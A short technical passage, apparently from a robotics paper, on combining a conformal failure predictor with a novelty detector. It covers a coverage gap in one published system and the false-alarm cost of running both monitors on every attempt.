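The failure predictor may also be less reliable when the input is unfamiliar. If the scene differs from those used for calibration, the conformal limit on false alarms may no longer hold, and a low failure score is weaker evidence that the robot will succeed. A novelty detector that scores the first image can warn of this before the robot moves.

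Since many unfamiliar scenes cause no trouble, slowing the robot or asking a person to watch is often better than stopping it. The failure predictor should also run whether or not the novelty alarm goes off. In Zhu and colleagues' system, it runs only after a novelty alarm, which left 216 altered attempts without a failure score, including 45 that failed. An attempt in which a bowl slips in a familiar scene would also get no score. Running both monitors on every attempt avoids this gap but causes more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of successful attempts, together they could flag up to 10%.
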